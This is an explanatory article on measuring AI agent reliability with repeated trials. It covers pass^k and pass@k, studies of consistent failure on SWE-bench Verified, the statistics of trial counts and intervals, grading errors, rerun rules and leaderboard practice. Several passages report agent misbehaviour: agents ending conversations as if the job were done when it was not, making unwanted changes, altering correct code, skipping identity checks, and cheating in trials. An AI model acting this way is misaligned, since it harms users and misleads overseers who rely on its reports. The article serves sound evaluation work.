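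Most models handled the failing tools and altered formats well. Rewording a request, such as asking to leave on "Friday AM" instead of "Friday morning", caused more trouble, and its effect varied widely between models. An agent could therefore have an excellent pass^k on one wording of a bug report and do much worse on another. A tester could include this variation by wording each trial differently, but the score would then measure something broader than consistency on an unchanged task.

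Rabanser's group found that overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. However, a model that consistently fails also gets a high outcome consistency score, so a high score may not mean that a smaller model reliably succeeds. The results may also not apply to coding agents, because neither benchmark is a coding benchmark and each used only one harness.

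### The kind of failure

Pass^k, like pass@k, gives every failure the same weight. Rabanser and colleagues describe two hypothetical file-management agents that each succeed 80% of the time. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder. The other has permanently deleted shared documents and overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild. If the two agents fail equally often on each task, they have the same pass^k score.

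Passing trials can hide problems too. An airline agent might change the right booking without first checking the caller's identity. A grader that checks only the final booking would pass the agent every time, giving it a perfect pass^k. To find violations like this, Rabanser's group had a language model read the record of each trial. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and the newest models committed far fewer violations overall. The group leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average.

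For unattended work, it also matters whether anyone would notice a failure. In Microsoft's example, an agent tells a hotel guest that it has added a request for a quiet room, but the booking hasn't changed, and the guest finds out at check-in. *One Success Isn't Reliability* examined almost 80,000 failed trials by 12 models on the business workflows. In 81% of them, the agent had changed at least one record and then ended the conversation normally, as if it had finished the job. In 43%, it had made a change that nobody wanted.

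Two agents with the same pass^k could require very different amounts of checking, because an agent that reports its own failures is much easier to supervise. Rabanser's group asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing. Recent models' ratings matched their average success rate more closely than earlier models' ratings did. But the models' ability to rate successes higher than failures improved only on the customer service tasks. On the research tasks it didn't improve noticeably, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

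### Consistently wrong

To study repeated failures by coding agents, Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using mini-SWE-agent. The last column counts the tasks on which the agent submitted a patch in all five trials and failed every time.

| Model | pass@1 | Trials with a patch submitted | Always submitted, always failed |
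|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 97% | 7 tasks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 70% | 4 tasks |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 100% | 19 tasks |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 99% | 33 tasks |

With five trials and k = 5, a task scores zero on pass^k whether the agent failed all five trials or only one. A second attempt will usually succeed on a task the agent failed only once, provided that something can detect the failure, but if the agent misunderstands the task every time, another attempt will probably produce the same mistake.

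One task involved Astropy, an astronomy library. The correct fix was to remove four lines that converted a certain kind of data when a user added it to a table. In all five trials, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that it would be removed in future, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 made the same mistake in all of its trials, in about seven steps.

Mehta found that an agent's five wrong patches for a task were much more alike than patches for different tasks. This is weak evidence of a repeated misreading, because any two patches to the same part of a program will share some text. The overlap between models is more persuasive. On seven tasks, at least three of the four models submitted a patch every time and failed every time. All four models failed every attempt at eight tasks, though the tests may be at fault in some of those, given the problems OpenAI found in this benchmark.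 Asking Claude and GPT-5 to explain the bug before editing hardly changed their success rates.

Consistent mistakes don't raise pass^k, because it counts only passes. They can mislead someone who has no grader and treats agreement between several attempts as a sign that they are correct. Gemini's failures were often easier to spot. On a task in the plotting library Matplotlib, it repeated the same search and reading commands in all five trials until it reached the 250-step limit. These trials wasted money, but Gemini submitted no patch that could be mistaken for a fix.

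The study also measured how consistently the agents worked by comparing the number of steps, the commands and the submitted patches across trials. Similarity is scored from 0 to 1.

| Model | Similarity of patches | Similarity of commands | Variation in number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.13 | 0.13 | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.42 | 0.32 | 44.9% |
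| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.31 | 0.12 | 58.1% |

These kinds of consistency are barely related. Claude's number of steps varied least, but its patches were the least similar, according to the paper's table. The paper's text contradicts the table by calling Claude's patches the most consistent. Gemini had the most similar commands and patches, partly because it got stuck in loops.

Measuring how similar an agent's patches, methods or step counts are across trials is not a substitute for pass^k. Claude had the highest pass^5, passing 27 of the 50 tasks all five times, and no other model passed enough trials to match that. Its patches were also the least similar, which is possible because a bug can have several correct fixes. Similar methods do make an agent's work easier to review and audit, and a steady number of steps makes its costs easier to predict. A team that needs either has to measure it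 separately from pass^k.

Every task in SWE-bench Verified also has a bug to fix, so a pass^k score on it doesn't measure whether an agent leaves correct code alone. Mehta tested this on ten tasks by applying the correct fix before giving the agent the original bug report. All four models changed the correct code in most trials, at rates from 60% to 90%. Only GPT-5 often finished without making a change, doing so in 40% of trials.

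## How many trials are needed, and what should a report contain?

In the study of repeated failures described above, Claude passed 27 of 50 tasks in all five trials, which gives a pass^5 of 54%. Repeating the study would probably give a somewhat different score, because Claude might fail a trial on one of those 27 tasks, and a different set of 50 bugs might be easier or harder to fix.

More trials reduce the uncertainty that comes from variation between trials, but not the uncertainty that comes from the limited choice of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions the same way every time. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test wouldn't change either score, but on another 100 questions of the same kind each score could easily shift by five, so the two-question lead is weak evidence that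 the second model is better.

The standard error of a score is roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. For pass@1, with N tasks and n trials per task, its square has two parts:

standard error² = (variance of p between tasks) / N + (average of p(1 − p)) / (N × n)

More runs reduce the error from variation between runs, but not the error from sampling tasks. DeepSWE-preview's runs in R2E-Gym had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of similar ones, a single run has a standard error of 2.1 points. Averaging ten runs reduces it to 1.6 points, and no number of runs could reduce it below the 1.5 points that come from sampling tasks.

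An estimate of how well an agent fixes bugs in general has to account for the choice of tasks, but a team that tests an agent on the team's own recurring jobs can ignore that choice, because those are the only jobs it cares about.

Published intervals often leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a programming language used in business software, runs each agent five times and calculates a 95% interval by resampling the five overall scores. *BC-Bench* explains that this interval covers only the variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks. The error bars on Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* extend from the lowest run's score to the highest. Such bars tend to get longer as testers add runs, even though the average becomes more certain.

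### The margin on a pass^3 score

With exactly three trials per task, each task adds either 0 or 1 to the pass^3 count. If the score over N tasks is s, its standard error is √(s(1 − s)/N). With 100 tasks and a score of 30%, the standard error is 4.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 21% to 39%.

To see how much extra trials help, suppose an agent always passes 20 of 100 tasks, never passes 40, and has a 63% chance per trial of passing each of the other 40. Its true pass^3 is 30%. The table gives the standard error of the estimate in percentage points.

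| Trials per task | 3 | 5 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For these 100 tasks only | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0 |
| For similar tasks in general | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Running 100 tasks ten times each takes 1,000 trials. Running 333 tasks three times each takes about the same number and would give a standard error of 2.5 points when the score is used to estimate performance on similar tasks. For most benchmarks, adding tasks is therefore better than adding trials per task, although someone has to write and check each new task.

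The exact formulas need n to be at least k, but when n equals k, one unlucky failure removes a whole task from pass^k. A better minimum is twice k, which also lets the tester separate the two uncertainties. For pass^3 measured with three trials per task, the variances per task are:

- from variation between trials: pass^3 − pass^6
- from the choice of tasks: pass^6 − (pass^3)²

Dividing each variance by N and taking the square root gives the standard errors. For the agent in the example, which has a pass^6 of 22.5%, the standard errors are 2.7 percentage points from trials and 3.7 from tasks.

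Six trials contain 20 different groups of three, but the groups overlap, so treating them as 20 independent results gives a confidence interval that is far too narrow.

The simple formula for the standard error also fails for scores near 0% or 100%. If an agent doesn't pass all three trials on any of 20 tasks, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, but an agent with a true pass^3 of 13.9% would get that result 5% of the time. Hariri and colleagues cite evidence that such intervals are unreliable on small benchmarks, and they favour Bayesian intervals or others designed for small samples.

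### How many runs does a small difference take?

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs a tester needs to detect a difference in pass@1 between two agents, where a run is one trial of every task. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference, the number of runs per agent is:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good agents would appear to differ in 5% of such tests. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance that the test detects a true difference of Δ. The formula follows from requiring Δ to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between two averages of n runs, which is σ√(2/n).

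The median standard deviation in their experiments was 1.5 points. With that deviation, detecting a 2-point difference takes 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)² ≈ 8.8 runs, which rounds up to 9. Detecting a 1-point difference takes four times as many, or about 36.

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
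| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Raising the power from 80% to 95% increases the number of runs needed from 9 to 15. With one run of each agent and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the smallest difference a tester could detect with 80% power is about 6 points.

These numbers apply to pass@1 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. On 100 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be about √5 times as large, so detecting a 2-point difference would take about 45 runs, which is the same 4,500 trials per agent. The calculation also doesn't include variation from the choice of tasks, so nine runs could show that one agent is better on these 500 tasks without showing that it would be better on another 500.

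The formula works for pass^3 if σ is the standard deviation of pass^3 between sets of three runs. For the agent in the 100-task example, σ is 2.7 points, so detecting a 5-point difference from a similar agent would take five sets, or 15 trials per task.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, much of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks cancels out, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference between the agents' scores on each task.

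Wang considers two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems. If the analysis doesn't pair the two models' results by problem, their scores must differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Either pairing the results or averaging over many trials lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

Extra trials can be much more useful for comparing two similar agents than for measuring one. Wang compared two models trained from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified. The choice of tasks contributed only about a sixth as much standard error to the difference between their scores as variation between trials did. Averaging over 36 trials per task would cut the total standard error by roughly three quarters.

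Wang also gives a rule of thumb for comparing two agents after one run of each. The standard error of the difference between their pass rates is about √(m(1 − m)/N), where m is the pass rate and N is the number of tasks. For two agents that solve about half of 500 tasks, that is 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points (two standard errors) could easily be chance.

One way to compare two pass^k scores on the same tasks is to count the tasks that pass every trial with one agent setup but not the other. Suppose a new harness raises an agent's pass^3 from 30% to 40% on 100 tasks. If we treat the scores as coming from unrelated samples, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 6.7 points and isn't significant. But suppose that with the new harness, 14 tasks start passing all three trials and 4 stop. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would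 occur about 3% of the time.

This is McNemar's test. For larger counts, testers usually calculate (gains − losses)² / (gains + losses) and call the result significant at the 5% level if that value exceeds 3.84. Here the value is 10²/18, or about 5.6.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents that operate a desktop computer three times on each task. They analyzed the results with McNemar's test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The Wilcoxon test compares the number of passes on each task, so it picks up a rise from one pass to two. In one experiment, they rewrote the instructions to state the requirements for success explicitly.

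| Model | pass^3 before | pass^3 after | Net gain in all-pass tasks | Average change in passes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 22 (significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 9 (not significant) | 0.14 (significant) |

With the clearer instructions, Claude passed all three trials on a significant number of additional tasks. Kimi passed more trials, but often not all three on the same task. McNemar's test is the right one for a claim about pass^k. A tester should choose the test before seeing the results, because trying both makes it more likely that one will be significant by chance.

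### How grading errors affect each score

All of these calculations treat the grader's verdicts as correct. If the grader wrongly fails 3% of correct trials at random, a task that the agent always solves will pass all three trials only 0.97³, or 91.3%, of the time. If the grader wrongly passes 3% of incorrect trials at random, a task that the agent never solves will have a pass@3 of 1 − 0.97³, or 8.7%.

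| k | 1 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass^k on an always-solved task, with 3% wrong fails | 97% | 91.3% | 78.4% | 54.4% |
| pass@k on a never-solved task, with 3% wrong passes | 3% | 8.7% | 21.6% | 45.6% |

When a grader wrongly fails some correct solutions, pass@k on easy tasks barely drops, and the always-solved task would still have a pass@3 above 99.99%. Wrongly passing incorrect solutions adds almost nothing to pass^k on hard tasks. A benchmark with slightly unreliable grading can give a useful pass@1 but a badly distorted pass^20, because one wrongly failed trial out of 20 is enough to fail the task.

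Many grading errors aren't random. A test like the one that required an unmentioned warning message in scikit-learn may reject every trial, so the task counts as unsolved under all three scores. Other tests accept only one of several valid designs. Suppose an agent always writes correct code but uses the accepted design half the time. The task will have a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%, so the agent will wrongly appear unreliable.

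OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found both kinds of error. An automated review flagged 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and experienced engineers flagged 249. The automated review identified tests that check too little as the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, while the engineers found such tests in 9.4%. The best models still passed 80.3% of the tasks, so at least some of the broken tasks must have accepted submissions.

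SWE-bench Verified has similar problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an estimated error rate of 5% to 10% for the benchmark's tasks. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests. Not all of these rejections indicate grading errors, because a maintainer may reject working code for its style. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, but this is doubtful because OpenAI found that some tests were overly strict.

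Correcting faulty tasks can change agents' scores a lot without changing their ranking much. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (*Benchmarks as Software*). After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order stayed nearly the same. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that no task remained unsolved in the repaired version, so at least some of the tasks with a pass@k of zero had been faulty.

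### Machines, time limits and token limits

Infrastructure faults can also cause a trial to fail when it would otherwise have passed. Anthropic measured a 5.8% infrastructure error rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under strict memory limits. If those errors had occurred at random, a task that the agent otherwise always solved would have had a pass^3 of 83.6%. The actual effect was smaller, because most of the crashed trials would have failed anyway.

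Giving agents up to three times the specified resources cut the error rate to 2.1% without significantly changing the success rate. Beyond that, success rose faster than errors fell, because agents could use methods that needed more memory. On a task that involved fitting a statistical model, some agents began by installing several large Python packages. This worked under generous limits. Under tight limits, the machine ran out of memory before these agents had written any code, but an agent that did the mathematics with Python's standard library could still succeed.

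Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten trials each. It recommends being sceptical of leaderboard leads below 3 points unless the test configurations are known to match. Running more trials on the same machines wouldn't remove this kind of difference, because it affects every run in the same direction.

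Time limits also affect scores. In 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted a score to Terminal-Bench after giving its agent 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks had a five-minute limit. Terminal-Bench (2025) replaced the score with a footnote until the company resubmitted. Version 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and Terminal-Bench says the strongest models rarely or never reach that limit. Most of the remaining errors are refusals or replies that exceed the maximum length. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes hit both the time and length limits, and used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

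### Which failed trials may the tester run again?

A tester can fairly repeat a trial if something unrelated to the agent ended it, such as a power cut or a network failure. The tester should set this rule before looking at the scores, and must apply it whether or not the agent seemed likely to pass. If the agent itself used up the allowed memory, time or tokens, the trial is a failure under the stated limits.

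Rerunning ordinary failures makes a pass@1 score closer to pass@2. An agent with a 60% chance of passing a task would have an 84% chance if the tester reran every failure once and kept the better result. Its pass^3 would rise from 21.6% to 59.3%.

Adding a trial only after a failure still inflates the average score, even if the tester keeps both results. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task, and the tester runs a second trial only if it fails the first. Half the time the task scores 100%, a quarter of the time it scores 50%, and a quarter of the time it scores zero, so the average is 62.5%. Extra trials are harmless only if the decision to add them doesn't depend on the results.

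Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* explains that a submission to Terminal-Bench may combine several jobs, for example to "rerun failed tasks". This is reasonable for tasks that crashed, but rerunning tasks where the agent produced wrong code would bias the score. Harbor makes submitted jobs public, so reviewers can check for this.

Refusals on safety grounds are harder to score. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives zero to an attempt that the model itself refuses. If the model's provider blocks an attempt, the testers rerun it up to ten times and give it zero only if every rerun is blocked too. Suppose a provider randomly blocks half of all attempts at a task that the agent otherwise always solves. A user would see three successes in a row 12.5% of the time, but the agent would almost always pass all three scored attempts. Rerunning blocked attempts makes sense for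 measuring what the model can do, but the resulting score can overstate how dependable the service is.

When a benchmark changes, the tester may not need to repeat the trials. Terminal-Bench uses version numbers to distinguish three kinds of change. A change to the tasks, instructions or resources requires new trials, a change to the grader requires only regrading the saved results, and a change to the documentation requires neither.

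### What the leaderboards report

Current leaderboards mostly rank agents by their average success on a single trial, whether they run each task once or several times.

SWE-bench gives one figure per entry, the percentage of tasks solved. Its Verified leaderboard mixes simple agents with systems that make several attempts at a task and review them before submitting one. The score counts only one submission per task, but choosing among several attempts may have raised it.

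Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1 uses five trials per task and reports the average with a margin. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% ± 2.2, and Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% ± 2.0, which is too close to rank the top two. The margins are also too narrow to be 95% intervals that account for the choice of tasks. Such an interval for GPT-5.5 would be ±3.5 points even if all 445 trials were independent. The instructions for the current version, 4.1, still specify five trials.

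SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new GitHub issues, runs each model five times in one fixed harness. It reports the average score, its standard error and pass@5, and warns against publishing only the best run. For example, publishing only the best of DeepSWE-preview's ten runs in R2E-Gym would overstate its average score by 2.6 points.

Senior SWE-Bench is one of the few benchmarks that report pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3. In July 2026, three models tied for first place with a pass@1 of 34.7%, and *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) ranked them by pass@3. Each model had solved 33 tasks, but all three solved only 13 of the same tasks. Claude Fable 5 led on pass@3 and pass^3. The pass@1 figures seem to use only one of the three trials, since 33 of the 95 scored tasks is 34.7%.

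By contrast, CodeAgentBench's *SWE-Bench-Pro agent results* (2026) sorts agents by pass@3. Its top score of 37.7% isn't comparable with a pass@1 from another leaderboard.

| Leaderboard | Trials per task | Main score | Other repeated-trial scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | No repeated-trial score | Share of tasks solved | None |
| Terminal-Bench | 5 | Average success | None |
| SWE-rebench | 5 | Average success | pass@5 |
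| Artificial Analysis | 3 | pass@1 or average score | None |
| Senior SWE-Bench | 3 | pass@1 | pass@3, pass^3 |
| CodeAgentBench | 3 | pass@3 | pass^3, average success |

Most of these leaderboards already run enough trials to publish pass^3. Doing so would mainly require releasing results that they already have.

Artificial Analysis would also have to define a pass for one of its three benchmarks, FrontierCode, where an acceptable submission can score from 70% to 100%. Its overall index averages FrontierCode with two pass-or-fail benchmarks, so the index isn't a pass rate.

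### What to publish

A table of the number of passes, c, and trials, n, for every task is the most useful thing a tester can publish. Readers can use these counts to calculate all three scores for any k up to the smallest n, find the mixed tasks and estimate uncertainty. With the same table for another agent, they can also run a paired comparison.

The number of trials, n, can differ between tasks. For instance, Ehrenberg excludes trials in which an agent cheated. If that leaves only two trials on a task, they are too few to calculate an exact pass^3, and readers couldn't tell this from a single overall n.

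A report should also contain:

- **Scores.** Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k, all from the same trials and at one stated k, with the formulas used.
- **Intervals.** A margin for each score, with a note on whether it covers variation between trials, the choice of tasks, or both.
- **Agent.** The exact model, its reasoning and temperature settings, and the name and version of the harness.
- **Limits.** The time, tokens and steps allowed per trial, whether the agent had internet access, and both the guaranteed and the maximum memory.
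- **Grading.** The version of the benchmark and grader, any judging model, any excluded tasks, and the known rates of wrong passes and wrong fails.
- **Reruns.** How the tester scored crashes, timeouts and refusals, which of them led to a rerun, and how many reruns there were for each agent.
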